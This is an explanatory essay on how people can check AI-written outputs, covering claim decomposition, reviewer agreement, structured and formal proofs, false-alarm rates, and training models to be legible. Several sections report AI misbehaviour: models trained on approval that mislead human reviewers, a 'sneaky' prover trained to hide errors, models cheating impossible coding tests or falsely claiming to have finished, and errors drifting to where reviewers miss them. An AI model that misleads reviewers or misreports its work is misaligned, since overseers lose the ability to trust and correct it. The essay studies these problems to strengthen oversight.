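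The system also let some authors approve their own code without a colleague reviewing it first. The researchers attributed no defects to these changes, but 0.33% of them were later reverted, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The paper doesn't say how many changes were self-approved, so the difference could be chance. The higher rate is still a reason for caution, because the system was meant to select changes with little drift and no spotlighted problems, which should have been reverted less often.

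### Showing marks after a first reading

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before seeing the AI's comments. *Why we still miss breast cancers* similarly advises radiologists to survey the images systematically before concentrating on the main finding.

Suppose the engineer first reads the report without marks and catches 50% of the errors. She then sees marks that cover 60% of the errors she missed, and catches 80% of the marked ones. This adds 24% of all the errors, for a total of 74%, compared with 56% in the first example, where she had the marks from the start. If she hurries the first reading and catches only 40%, her total is still about 69%.

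This estimate is optimistic, because the AI will probably miss many of the difficult errors that she misses. If its marks cover only 30% of the errors left after her first reading, the total with a full first reading is 62%. The second pass also takes time, so this method suits outputs where a missed error would have serious consequences.

She might also read less carefully if she knows marks are coming. Requiring her to record her own findings first would make that harder. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

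## Splitting an output into steps and single claims

Highlights leave most of a report without a verdict. A reviewer or a program can instead divide the whole report into small units, such as claims or steps, and judge each one. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that a single verdict on a whole response hides isolated errors because the text around them is correct. "Mostly accurate" would be a fair verdict on a report with one wrong claim in 40, but the engineer still wouldn't know which claim to fix.

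### From a paragraph to a set of verdicts

Suppose her report contains this paragraph:

> The north zone's cast-iron mains date from 1962 and burst 14 times in 2025 (source 4). They will burst twice as often by 2030 if the pressure does not change. The utility should therefore replace them first.

Checking programs usually use a language model to extract the claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), the model splits each sentence into single claims and replaces pronouns and incomplete names. It then restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, adds any assumptions the claim depends on, and revises claims that are too vague to check. A checker then finds evidence for each claim, judges whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts.

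The table applies these steps to the paragraph, assuming source 4 gives 14 bursts for the whole district rather than the north zone.

| Words in the report | Claim with context restored | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "date from 1962" | The north zone's cast-iron mains date from 1962 | Source 4 | Supported |
| "burst 14 times in 2025" | The north zone's cast-iron mains burst 14 times in 2025 | Source 4 | Not supported |
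| "They will burst twice as often by 2030" | If the pressure stays at its present level, the north zone's cast-iron mains will burst twice as often in 2030 as in 2025 | Source 4, cited one sentence earlier | Supported |
| "should therefore replace them first" | The utility should replace the north zone's cast-iron mains before any others | The claims above and the state of the other zones | Depends on the reasoning |

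"They will burst twice as often by 2030" is unclear alone, because "they" could be any mains. Even with the pronoun replaced, the claim could be false. If the utility is about to lower the pressure, bursts may not become more frequent, and a checker would reject a prediction that the report never made.

Missing context can also make a wrong claim look right. *Molecular Facts* (2024) warns that a claim cut too small can match evidence that doesn't support it. If the second claim were cut to "the mains burst 14 times in 2025", the figure for the whole district would seem to confirm it.

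Adding all the context to every claim isn't a good solution either. If each claim about the mains included the date 1962, one wrong date would make them all false, and the engineer couldn't see where the error was. *Molecular Facts* therefore looks for the shortest version of each claim that is still unambiguous. Units can also be too large. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring mistake was to treat a statement with several parts as one unit and accept it when the evidence supported only some of those parts. "Date from 1962 and burst 14 times" could be accepted this way because source 4 confirms the date.

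A model that rewrites a claim may accidentally correct it, so that the checker approves a claim that wasn't in the report. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* copies claims word for word to prevent this, but exact copying leaves pronouns such as "they" unexplained. Showing the original sentence beside each claim would let a reviewer catch both problems.

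Extraction seems to work well on short answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check in which two of its authors compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 responses they came from. They found one claim that misstated the response, 13 that made sense only in context, and three that the extraction had missed. Long reports appear to be harder, as the next example shows.

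The last step is to combine the verdicts. Two of the three factual claims in the engineer's paragraph have support, so it scores 67% on average, but it fails under a strict rule that allows no errors. An average is useful for comparing AI systems but less useful for deciding whether to act on a report, since a wrong street name and a wrong pipe length lower it equally.

### Claims with a citation elsewhere in the report

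The prediction about 2030 has no citation, but the sentence before it does. A program that checks only sentences with citations would skip the prediction. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the missing links between claims and citations in *DEER*, a benchmark for AI-written research reports.

Their program first sorts claims into six types. In their example, a report cites a source for the claim that certain solar cells exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the increase to layered materials, and the next paragraph predicts that solar farms will need less land. Neither claim has a citation, but both depend on the first and can inherit its source. A fourth claim, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, has no support anywhere in the report. The remaining types cover claims that need no outside source, such as a recap of an earlier section.

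For a sentence *s*, the program collects the citations

$$V(s) = C(s) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s)} C(k)$$

where *C*(*s*) is the set of citations in the sentence itself and *R*(*s*) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on. A language model decides which sentences belong in *R*(*s*). The inherited citations are only candidates, so a later step still has to read each source and decide whether it supports the claim.

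Han and colleagues had people label 728 claims from two reports. Of the claims that the program could in principle check against a source, 62.5% had their own citation and 37.5% depended on one elsewhere. Letting claims inherit citations raised the share that the program could check to about 91%. About 71% of the citations the program recovered were right. Taking every citation near the claim found more of the right ones (up to 93%) but added many irrelevant ones. Two reports are too few to show how common missing citations are, but they suggest that a tool limited to cited sentences could skip a large part of a report.

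Extraction was less complete than in the test with short answers. With the low-cost settings that Han and colleagues chose, the program found about 91% of the claims that people had identified. The other 9% would get no verdict, and a reviewer who saw only the list of verdicts would not know they existed.

The hurricane claim has no source, so it doesn't lower the benchmark's factuality score, which is the share of sourced claims that their sources support. A separate score measures how many claims have evidence. The engineer should therefore ask for a list of the claims without a source, which may be short and is probably the best place to start checking.

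### Agreement between reviewers

Small units should make judgements less subjective, because two people who disagree about whether a report is "fairly accurate" can still agree that it gives the wrong date. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, averaging a little over 200 words each. Three people rated how faithful each summary as a whole was to its source, and three people judged it piece by piece, usually one clause at a time. The researchers averaged the yes-or-no verdicts on the pieces to get a score.

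Scores for the same story summary had a standard deviation of 18.5 points out of 100 when raters scored the whole summary at once, and 6.8 when they judged it clause by clause. For the biomedical summaries, the standard deviation fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and from 11.7 to 9.3 for a set in which the researchers had stopped the AI models from copying long phrases. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

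The ratings of whole story summaries came from an earlier project, so part of the largest drop may reflect different raters and instructions. Averaging also reduces the spread by itself. If a summary has 25 clauses and each rater has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one, their scores will have a standard deviation of only about 6 points, even though each rater misjudges two or three clauses on average. Close agreement on a score therefore doesn't show that reviewers find the same errors, or most of them.

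Judging every clause takes a lot of work, so Krishna and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each person judged a random half of the clauses. These scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between raters rose by 30–40%. Judging half the clauses is reasonable for comparing AI systems, but it is much riskier for someone who has to approve a particular report, because if the report contains only one error, a random half has a 50% chance of leaving it out.

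The researchers expected highlights in the source text to speed up the work, but the highlights made little difference. Raters judged 100 clauses, 50 of which the researchers had altered.

| | No highlights | Automatic highlights | Highlights chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Median time per clause | 41.4 s | 48.2 s | 40.4 s |
| Median time, first five clauses | 115.6 s | 84.6 s | 60.4 s |

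Highlights saved time only at the start, before the raters knew the story. This partly explains why links helped patients so much more in the experiment with medical notes, since the patients answered only one question about each set of notes. The engineer is more like the patients if her ten claims come from ten documents, and more like these raters if they all come from one.

A later study, *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), found that splitting helps with some judgements and harms others. Six physicians evaluated 300 answers to patients' questions, some by other physicians and some by AI models, with three physicians rating each answer. They judged some answers as a whole and others by rating up to six sentences, each in the context of the full answer. Agreement scores run from 0, the level that random choices would give, to 1.

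| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Agreement on whether the answer communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average time per answer | 239 s | 460 s |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.37 | 3.40 |

When physicians rated single sentences instead of whole answers, they agreed more about correctness but much less about relevance. A sentence of background may seem irrelevant alone and still help to answer the question. Rating sentences also raised agreement about risks, but that gain nearly vanished when the ratings were combined into one yes-or-no verdict per answer. Rating every sentence took almost twice as long as rating the whole answer and left confidence unchanged. According to Bologna and colleagues, rating only three sentences took close to the same time as rating a whole answer,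 and agreement on correctness stayed high.

The high agreement on correctness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the physicians rated nearly all the sentences correct. They would have agreed perfectly if they had approved every sentence without reading it. As in *LongEval*, the main comparison contained no deliberately inserted errors, so it doesn't show which method finds more errors.

The method also changed which answers looked best. Physicians' own answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence, while the AI answers scored above 0.9 either way. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked the physicians' answers down for being short. Another possibility is that the short answers left out something important, which raters could penalise when judging a whole answer but not when judging a single sentence.

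### Steps in a mathematical solution

*LongEval* and *CQA-Eval* measured agreement, while *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people found a known error and the step that contained it. The 125 participants, all university students, each checked ten AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom floor from the number and size of its tiles. Nine of each person's ten solutions contained an error in one step.

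Each student used one of four formats. The plain version showed the model's step-by-step reasoning, called its chain of thought, as ordinary text. The step version revealed one step at a time, the program version showed the steps as lines of simple code, and the graph version showed them as boxes connected by arrows. The last three also repeated the key facts beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour.

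| | Plain text | Steps | Program | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step located | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

People did significantly better with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, both on verdicts and on locating the wrong step. Verdict performance did not differ significantly among the interactive formats, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper prints the same overall test result for verdicts, locations and times, which is very unlikely for three different measures, so at least some of those figures are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons with plain text are better evidence. For locating the wrong step, the comparison between graph and plain text had a *p* value below 0.001.

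Each student saw only one correct solution, so a student who called every solution wrong would have got 90% of the verdicts right, more than the average in any format. The experiment therefore hardly measured false alarms, and the higher verdict scores may partly reflect greater suspicion. The location results are more informative, because a student can't find the step with the error just by calling every solution wrong.

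The experiment also doesn't show that dividing the text caused the improvement. The plain version already presented the reasoning in steps, and the other versions added summaries, colours and controls, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test separately.

The solutions had only four to seven steps, and students took about a minute to check each one. A graph of seven boxes fits on a screen, so a reader can see at once where each number comes from. A graph of the engineer's 40 claims might still be readable, but one with 400 would need groups and summaries.

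### Structured proofs

Mathematicians have long faced the same problem with proofs, which can run to hundreds of steps. Ayala-Rincón and Silva explain in *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics* that too much detail can make readers lose sight of the main idea, while too little leaves them to fill the gaps, and they may not see why a step is correct or incorrect.

The mathematics education researcher Uri Leron and the computer scientist Leslie Lamport both proposed arranging proofs in levels. The top level gives the main steps, each step has its own proof one level down, and so on until the steps are simple enough to accept. Leron mainly wanted to make proofs easier to understand, while Lamport wanted to make it much harder to prove false statements.

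A proof of the false theorem that the square of every real number is greater than zero might treat positive numbers in one case and negative numbers in another. Both cases are correct, so a reviewer who checks them separately will find nothing wrong. In a structured proof of the kind Lamport proposed, the writer also has to justify the final step, which combines the cases. That step requires every real number to be positive or negative, and a reader who sees this written out is more likely to notice that zero is neither.

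*Viewing and Editing Structured Proofs* describes a proof editor that puts a button beside each step to show or hide that step's proof. A reader can follow the top level first, then open the steps she doubts. But as with other collapsed text, she may never open the step that is wrong.

Evidence that people understand structured proofs better is mixed. In an experiment with undergraduates, those who read a structured proof were better at picking out a good summary of it than those who read an ordinary one. But they did somewhat worse on questions about why particular steps held, how to apply the ideas elsewhere and how to illustrate them with examples, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. In an earlier part of the research, many students complained that the structured proofs "jumped around" and that they had to search several places to put an argument together.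 The research tested comprehension and did not measure whether readers could find errors, and a practised reader might have less trouble with the format.

Researchers redesigned the usual two-column proof in school geometry to group information around familiar patterns in the diagram, and secondary-school students became significantly better at finding and correcting mistakes. This is limited evidence for splitting long AI outputs into steps, because the added link to the diagram may matter more than the division into steps, and a school proof is very short.

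### Machine-checked proofs

A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects a proof with one invalid step among 10,000. It checks the last step as reliably as the first. Apart from a fault in the checker itself, the remaining risk is that the proof establishes something other than what its author meant.

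A reader therefore still has to check the formal statement, including its assumptions and definitions. Symbols may not have their usual meaning. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who assumes the minus sign means ordinary subtraction could misunderstand a theorem that uses it. Assumptions can also contradict each other. For example, no even prime number is greater than 2, so the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion about such numbers.

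In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. For those results, mathematicians have to check the argument. Where a complete Lean proof exists, a computer can check the steps, and mathematicians can instead compare the formal statement with the theorem in the manuscript.

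Checking what a formal statement means is much easier when it uses definitions that mathematicians have already examined, but the model may have written new ones, and an error in one can change what the theorem means. The computer doesn't check the surrounding prose either. If an introduction claims that a theorem settles a famous problem, a reader has to decide whether the formal result is strong enough to support that claim.

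Most of the engineer's report can't be proved this way, because no rule of logic can establish how long a pipe is. A program could check the multiplication for the total cost, but she would still have to check the length and the price.

### Errors between units

An output can be wrong even if every unit in it is correct. Bologna and colleagues give drug dosages as an example of an error that can arise from how sentences combine. One sentence might correctly give the strength of a tablet and another a reasonable number of tablets, but that many tablets of that strength would exceed a safe dose.

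A reviewer can't compare every claim with every other claim and every combination of them, because forty claims form 780 pairs and some contradictions appear only when three claims are considered together. She can instead add a unit for each important inference. In the worked example, she would add a unit to check whether the age of the mains and the number of bursts are enough to put the north zone first. To judge that, she would need to know how the other zones compare, which the paragraph doesn't mention.

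Claim-checking programs may skip statements that a report derives from its own content. *DEER* treats these statements as needing no external evidence, so its claim checker gives them no verdict. Han and colleagues therefore added a second assessment, in which an AI judge scores the whole report on criteria such as reasoning, structure and completeness.

An omission also leaves no step or claim to check, but an expert can list in advance what the output should contain. For each of the 50 tasks in *DEER*, an expert wrote checkable statements of what a good report had to include. The researchers then compared AI judges' scores with experts' ratings of 45 reports. When the judges scored a few broad qualities, the average correlation was 0.66. Splitting these qualities into many detailed criteria left it about the same, at 0.64, while adding the experts' lists raised it to 0.73. The judges seem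 to have benefited more from knowing what to look for than from having smaller questions. The engineer could similarly list the facts she needs, such as the number of repairs in every zone, before she opens the report.

### False alarms that add up

Every extra unit is another chance to reject something correct. If a checker wrongly rejects a share *f* of correct units, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* correct units is

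$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With a false-alarm rate of 2% per unit, the engineer would see at least one warning in 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%, of reports whose 40 units are all correct.

| Correct units | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 2% | *f* = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 18% | 86% |
| 40 | 4% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The last column is close to what a real checker may produce. Han and colleagues tested their checker on claims that people had already judged, 82 with support and five without. With the settings they chose, it gave the right verdict on 77%, or 20 mistakes if they scored all 87. Since only five claims lacked support, at least 15 of the mistakes must have been failures to accept a supported claim, or 18% of the 82. At that rate, 40 correct claims would produce about seven false alarms. Checking each alarm for five minutes would take more than the engineer's half hour.

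Splitting claims further raises the chance of a false alarm unless the smaller claims are also easier to judge. If a checker splits 40 claims into 80 and the false-alarm rate stays at 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 55% to 80%. The rate would have to fall to about 1% to keep the chance at 55%.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and they often won't be. If all 40 claims depend on one badly scanned document, the checker may reject many of them or none. The average could still be 0.8 false alarms per report, but the engineer would see them in fewer reports, with more in each.

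She could reject a report only when it has at least two warnings. At a 2% false-alarm rate, this would cut the share of flawless 40-claim reports she rejects from 55% to 19%. But if the checker flags wrong claims 80% of the time, her chance of rejecting a 40-claim report with one wrong claim would also fall, from 91% to 47%.

Checking only the flagged claims a second time is usually better. If the second check clears 90% of the false alarms, the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.2% per claim, and only about 8% of flawless reports still contain a false alarm. If it also wrongly clears 10% of the real errors, the share of real errors caught falls from 80% to 72%. The second check has to use different evidence or a different method, because a checker that misread a source once will probably misread it again.

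## Training models to write outputs that people can check

Links, highlights and claim checkers help a reviewer check an existing output. Developers can also train a model to write text that is easier to check.

The usual way to train on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes outputs with high predicted ratings more likely. Suppose the water engineer gave the ratings. A model could earn her approval more often by getting the pipe length right, by showing its calculation and linking to the survey so that she can confirm the length in a minute, or by writing so fluently that she never doubts a wrong length. Her rating would be the same in each case, so ratings alone can't steer training away from fluent writing that hides errors.

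### Rewarding approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and could consult the story. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests.

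The researchers trained the story model with two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, reviewers in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| | Stories, reward from judged arguments | Stories, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
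|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

People's approval of the outputs rose, but the outputs hardly became more accurate. With the Arena reward, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 53% to 30%. With the other reward used on the story task, people did worse than chance.

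People probably became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept answers. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points under the Arena reward. A rough calculation from this and the figures in the table implies that wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 9 points as a share of all answers, while correct answers that people rejected fell by only about 2. If people had only become more willing to accept answers, the two changes would have been closer in size. People weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

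The trained model's arguments were more consistent, which gave readers fewer clues that an answer was wrong. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The same kind of contradiction also revealed wrong explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

The wrong programs also changed in structure, with fewer helper functions (small named parts that each do one job) and more tangled branching. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

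### Problems with the experiment

The experiment used small models from 2023, and later work has cast doubt on the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the experiment's code cut every story to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough of the story to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could teach little besides how to argue more persuasively.

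Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Arena reward, this time supplying the full stories and using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories accounted for much of the gain.

The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have favoured dense code, so the loss of helper functions could come partly from it rather than from any reward for fooling reviewers.

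In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen's group defends cutting long inputs by saying that popular training tools often do this, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to accept it. The group says it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The critique doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs, but it does undermine the claim that ordinary training produces such outputs. The critique is incomplete, since it reran only one of the three settings and no people judged the new answers. The most useful lesson is that ratings made without checking the sources can reward only what sounds right, whether they come from a model that wasn't given the story or an engineer who never opens the survey.

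Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. For longer solutions, however, rewarding only correctness has a drawback.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained an OpenAI model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People who judged the solutions under a time limit became slower and less accurate.

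The researchers' alternative trains two models against each other. A "prover" writes solutions. A "verifier", which is much smaller and stands in for a human reviewer, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Training goes in rounds:

1. The researchers collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. They then train the prover while the verifier stays fixed. The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles at random. The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that it finds convincing.
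3. They stop when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, reset both models to their starting state and begin the next round.

The sneaky role gives the verifier difficult examples. Without it, the verifier would learn mainly from ordinary mistakes and might accept a wrong solution that was written to look right.

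The reward in step 2 depends on *V′*, the verifier's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role:

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A solution fits the helpful role if its answer is correct, and the sneaky role if its answer is wrong. Suppose the prover writes four solutions that score 5, 4, 2 and 1, for an average of 3.

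| Solution | Score | *V′* | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 5 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong but plausible | 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and careless | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model in the helpful role gets no more reward for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow than for a careless wrong one. This part of the rule creates the pressure to write clearly.

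Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put correctness first and gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't fit its role, but it worked worse than their main rule. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise style instead of errors. Under the main rule, a tiny classifier could tell the two roles' solutions apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last. Reviewers face a similar risk if they come to associate good work with a particular layout.

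The verifier's size also affected the results. Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers caution that better training settings might have prevented the problems at either extreme.

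### Do people benefit?

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people can also check solutions that a small model can check. They gave 75 people solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. Every person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

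As the rounds went on, people became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions the prover wrote in its helpful role. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the untrained prover, which already wrote in the style of human-written maths. The trained prover solved substantially more problems, so training raised accuracy but left the solutions about as easy to check as they had been at the start.

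The test also left out about a third of the problems in each round, those for which the prover gave only correct or only incorrect answers. Half the solutions were wrong, so the results don't show how well people would check solutions from a model that rarely makes mistakes.

The evidence on the sneaky role is weaker. GPT-4 rated the validity of small parts of the wrong solutions. Over the rounds, the average rating rose while the worst stayed just as low, so the flaws became more isolated. In one example from a late round, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution looks sound except that it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads to four gallons instead of three and a share of $100 each instead of $75.

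According to the paper's abstract, people became worse at judging such solutions as training continued. This result comes from a ten-person pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have changed their accuracy. If the result is real, the same procedure trains one model to write more clearly and another to hide errors better, and a developer would have to be sure which one it had deployed. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the second model's subtle errors as practice material for AI critics. Experiments with people use seeded errors in a similar way.

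### The cost of legibility

The legible prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the other.

Whether legibility training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many errors reviewers would otherwise miss. Out of 100 problems, the more accurate model gets 20 wrong. If reviewers miss half of those errors, they accept ten wrong answers. The legible model gets 40 wrong, so reviewers could miss only a quarter of its errors to accept the same number. At these accuracies, legibility training reduces the number of wrong answers accepted only if it more than halves the share of errors that reviewers miss. Reviewers would also reject more answers, and someone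 would have to redo that work.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that training for legibility reduced accuracy largely because the same text had to help the model reach the answer and show a reader why it was right. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to be legible, and training a second to make its solution legible. They also worried that training a model's reasoning to look good could teach it to hide its intentions.

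Kim and Lee trained a "solver" only to produce correct answers, then froze it and trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions. They rewarded a faithful version of the translator for keeping the solver's answer and convincing a small verifier. They gave a sneaky version the true answer and rewarded it for arguing convincingly for a different answer.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
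| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in a game like Kirchner's | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems, so the rewriting reduced accuracy very little. The comparison with the single prover is less reliable because that prover had to write its proof without first working through the problem privately. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main reason for its low score.

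They also didn't test the solutions on people. The translator's outputs became shorter and more structured over the rounds, which could make them easier to check or just make them look tidier. As in the earlier experiment, all the problems were grade-school maths, with solutions shorter than a page.

A translator can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In this test, the solver was wrong on 43% of problems, and the translator nearly always kept its answer. Kim and Lee's reward penalises the faithful version for convincing explanations of wrong answers. But with their settings, an explanation that scores below the batch average always loses two points, while one that scores above it loses at most about 1.7. The reward therefore still gives the translator some incentive to make a wrong answer look better than average. The translator may also reach the solver's answer by an argument the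 solver never used. This is acceptable if the reviewer only needs to know whether the answer is right, but misleading if she wants to know how the solver worked.

Both games also need problems with known answers, and there is no answer key for whether the engineer's district should replace its mains. A developer could train a model on the parts of such reports that a program can check, such as figures copied from a database, and hope that the model learns to write the rest clearly too. Kirchner and colleagues hoped for this kind of transfer but did not test it.

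### Errors that survive approval

When a task has no answer key, developers tend to train models using people's approval instead. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the errors left after such training will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about using AI agents to do AI safety research, much of which depends on judgements with no clear test of success, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one.

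The mechanism doesn't require an AI system to intend deception. Suppose each batch of a model's reports contains ten arithmetic slips, of which reviewers catch 80%, and ten doubtful assumptions, of which they catch 20%. Suppose training then removes each type of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slips | 10 | 2 |
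| Doubtful assumptions | 10 | 8 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 10 | 3.2 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 10 | 6.8 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 32% |

The reports now contain half as many errors, and fewer get past reviewers. But reviewers also catch about two thirds fewer errors, so the improvement looks larger than it is, and each remaining error is harder to find. If the company responds by reviewing less, it could accept more errors than before. The outcome is worse still if the model also learns new ways to make errors look right, as the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

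Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect that people will miss errors in AI-written research. An AI system may make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Its arguments may become too hard for people to follow, and it can produce far more work than people can review carefully. Ten papers written by copies of one model may also all depend on the same mistaken assumption, because the copies share the same training. A reader who counts those papers as ten separate pieces of evidence will be much too confident.

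The paper makes an argument and doesn't test reviewers, but it cites signs of trouble in recent models. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues consider many of today's errors relatively easy to catch and worry mainly about harder tasks and later systems.

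### When a model chooses the structure

The same argument applies to layout. Suppose raters read only the first ten of a report's 40 claims, and each report has four wrong claims in random places. In about 30% of reports, all four errors come after the tenth claim, so the raters find nothing wrong and approve the report. Training then makes such reports more common. After enough training, nearly all the errors may come after the tenth claim, even though nobody planned to hide them.

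Training can shift headings and summaries in the same way. If raters concentrate on the summary, training favours summaries that leave out whatever they would have questioned. If they skip sections with dull headings, training won't remove doubtful claims from those sections. When a model chooses the order, headings and summary of its output, it therefore also affects where reviewers look.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss using an AI agent to select a few key papers from a large body of research. This would spare people from having to combine hundreds of related results, but they would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

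### Who should choose the structure

The simplest remedy is a fixed template. If a utility requires every report to list its assumptions first, then the figures behind the total cost, then the sources it rejected, a model can't hide those items deep in the report, and the engineer would learn where to find them. But the model still decides what to write under each heading, and training it on people's approval could teach it to fill the "Assumptions" section with harmless ones.

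Researchers have tested fixed formats, though not as a defence against this kind of training. In Hartley's experiments, standard headings helped people find information faster. The checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested did not help people reject more wrong answers, but its entries came from the agent's own account. A template filled in from an independent check might do better.

Another option is to have a second model arrange the output. Only the HANSEL experiment has tested something similar with people. A second model's selection of pages made their checking faster but not significantly more accurate. Kim and Lee's translator also separates writing from solving, but so far only a small verifier has evaluated its output.

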